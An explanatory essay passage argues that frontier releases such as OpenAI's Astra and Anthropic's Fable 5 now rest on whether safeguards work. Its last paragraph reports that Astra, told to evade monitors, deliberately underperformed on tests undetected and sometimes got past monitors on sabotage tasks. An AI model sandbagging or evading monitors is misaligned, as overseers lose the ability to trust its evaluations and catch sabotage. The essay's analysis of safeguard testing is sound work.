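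AI companies already release models they know have dangerous abilities, though with safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after results from the previous few days, it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it with stronger protection against misuse and additional monitoring.

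Similarly, Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills, but in June it released a later one to the public as Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, and it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

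These releases are not necessarily reckless. A model that finds security flaws also helps defenders fix them, and a dangerous ability behind a strong safeguard may do little harm. But the companies no longer claim that these models are unable to help with serious attacks, so a tendency to overestimate ability offers little protection, and the argument for safety now depends on whether the safeguards work.

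The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI found Astra much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 when it released the model, but testers can miss a jailbreak just as they can miss a dangerous ability. With safeguards, overestimation is the dangerous error, because it may lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.
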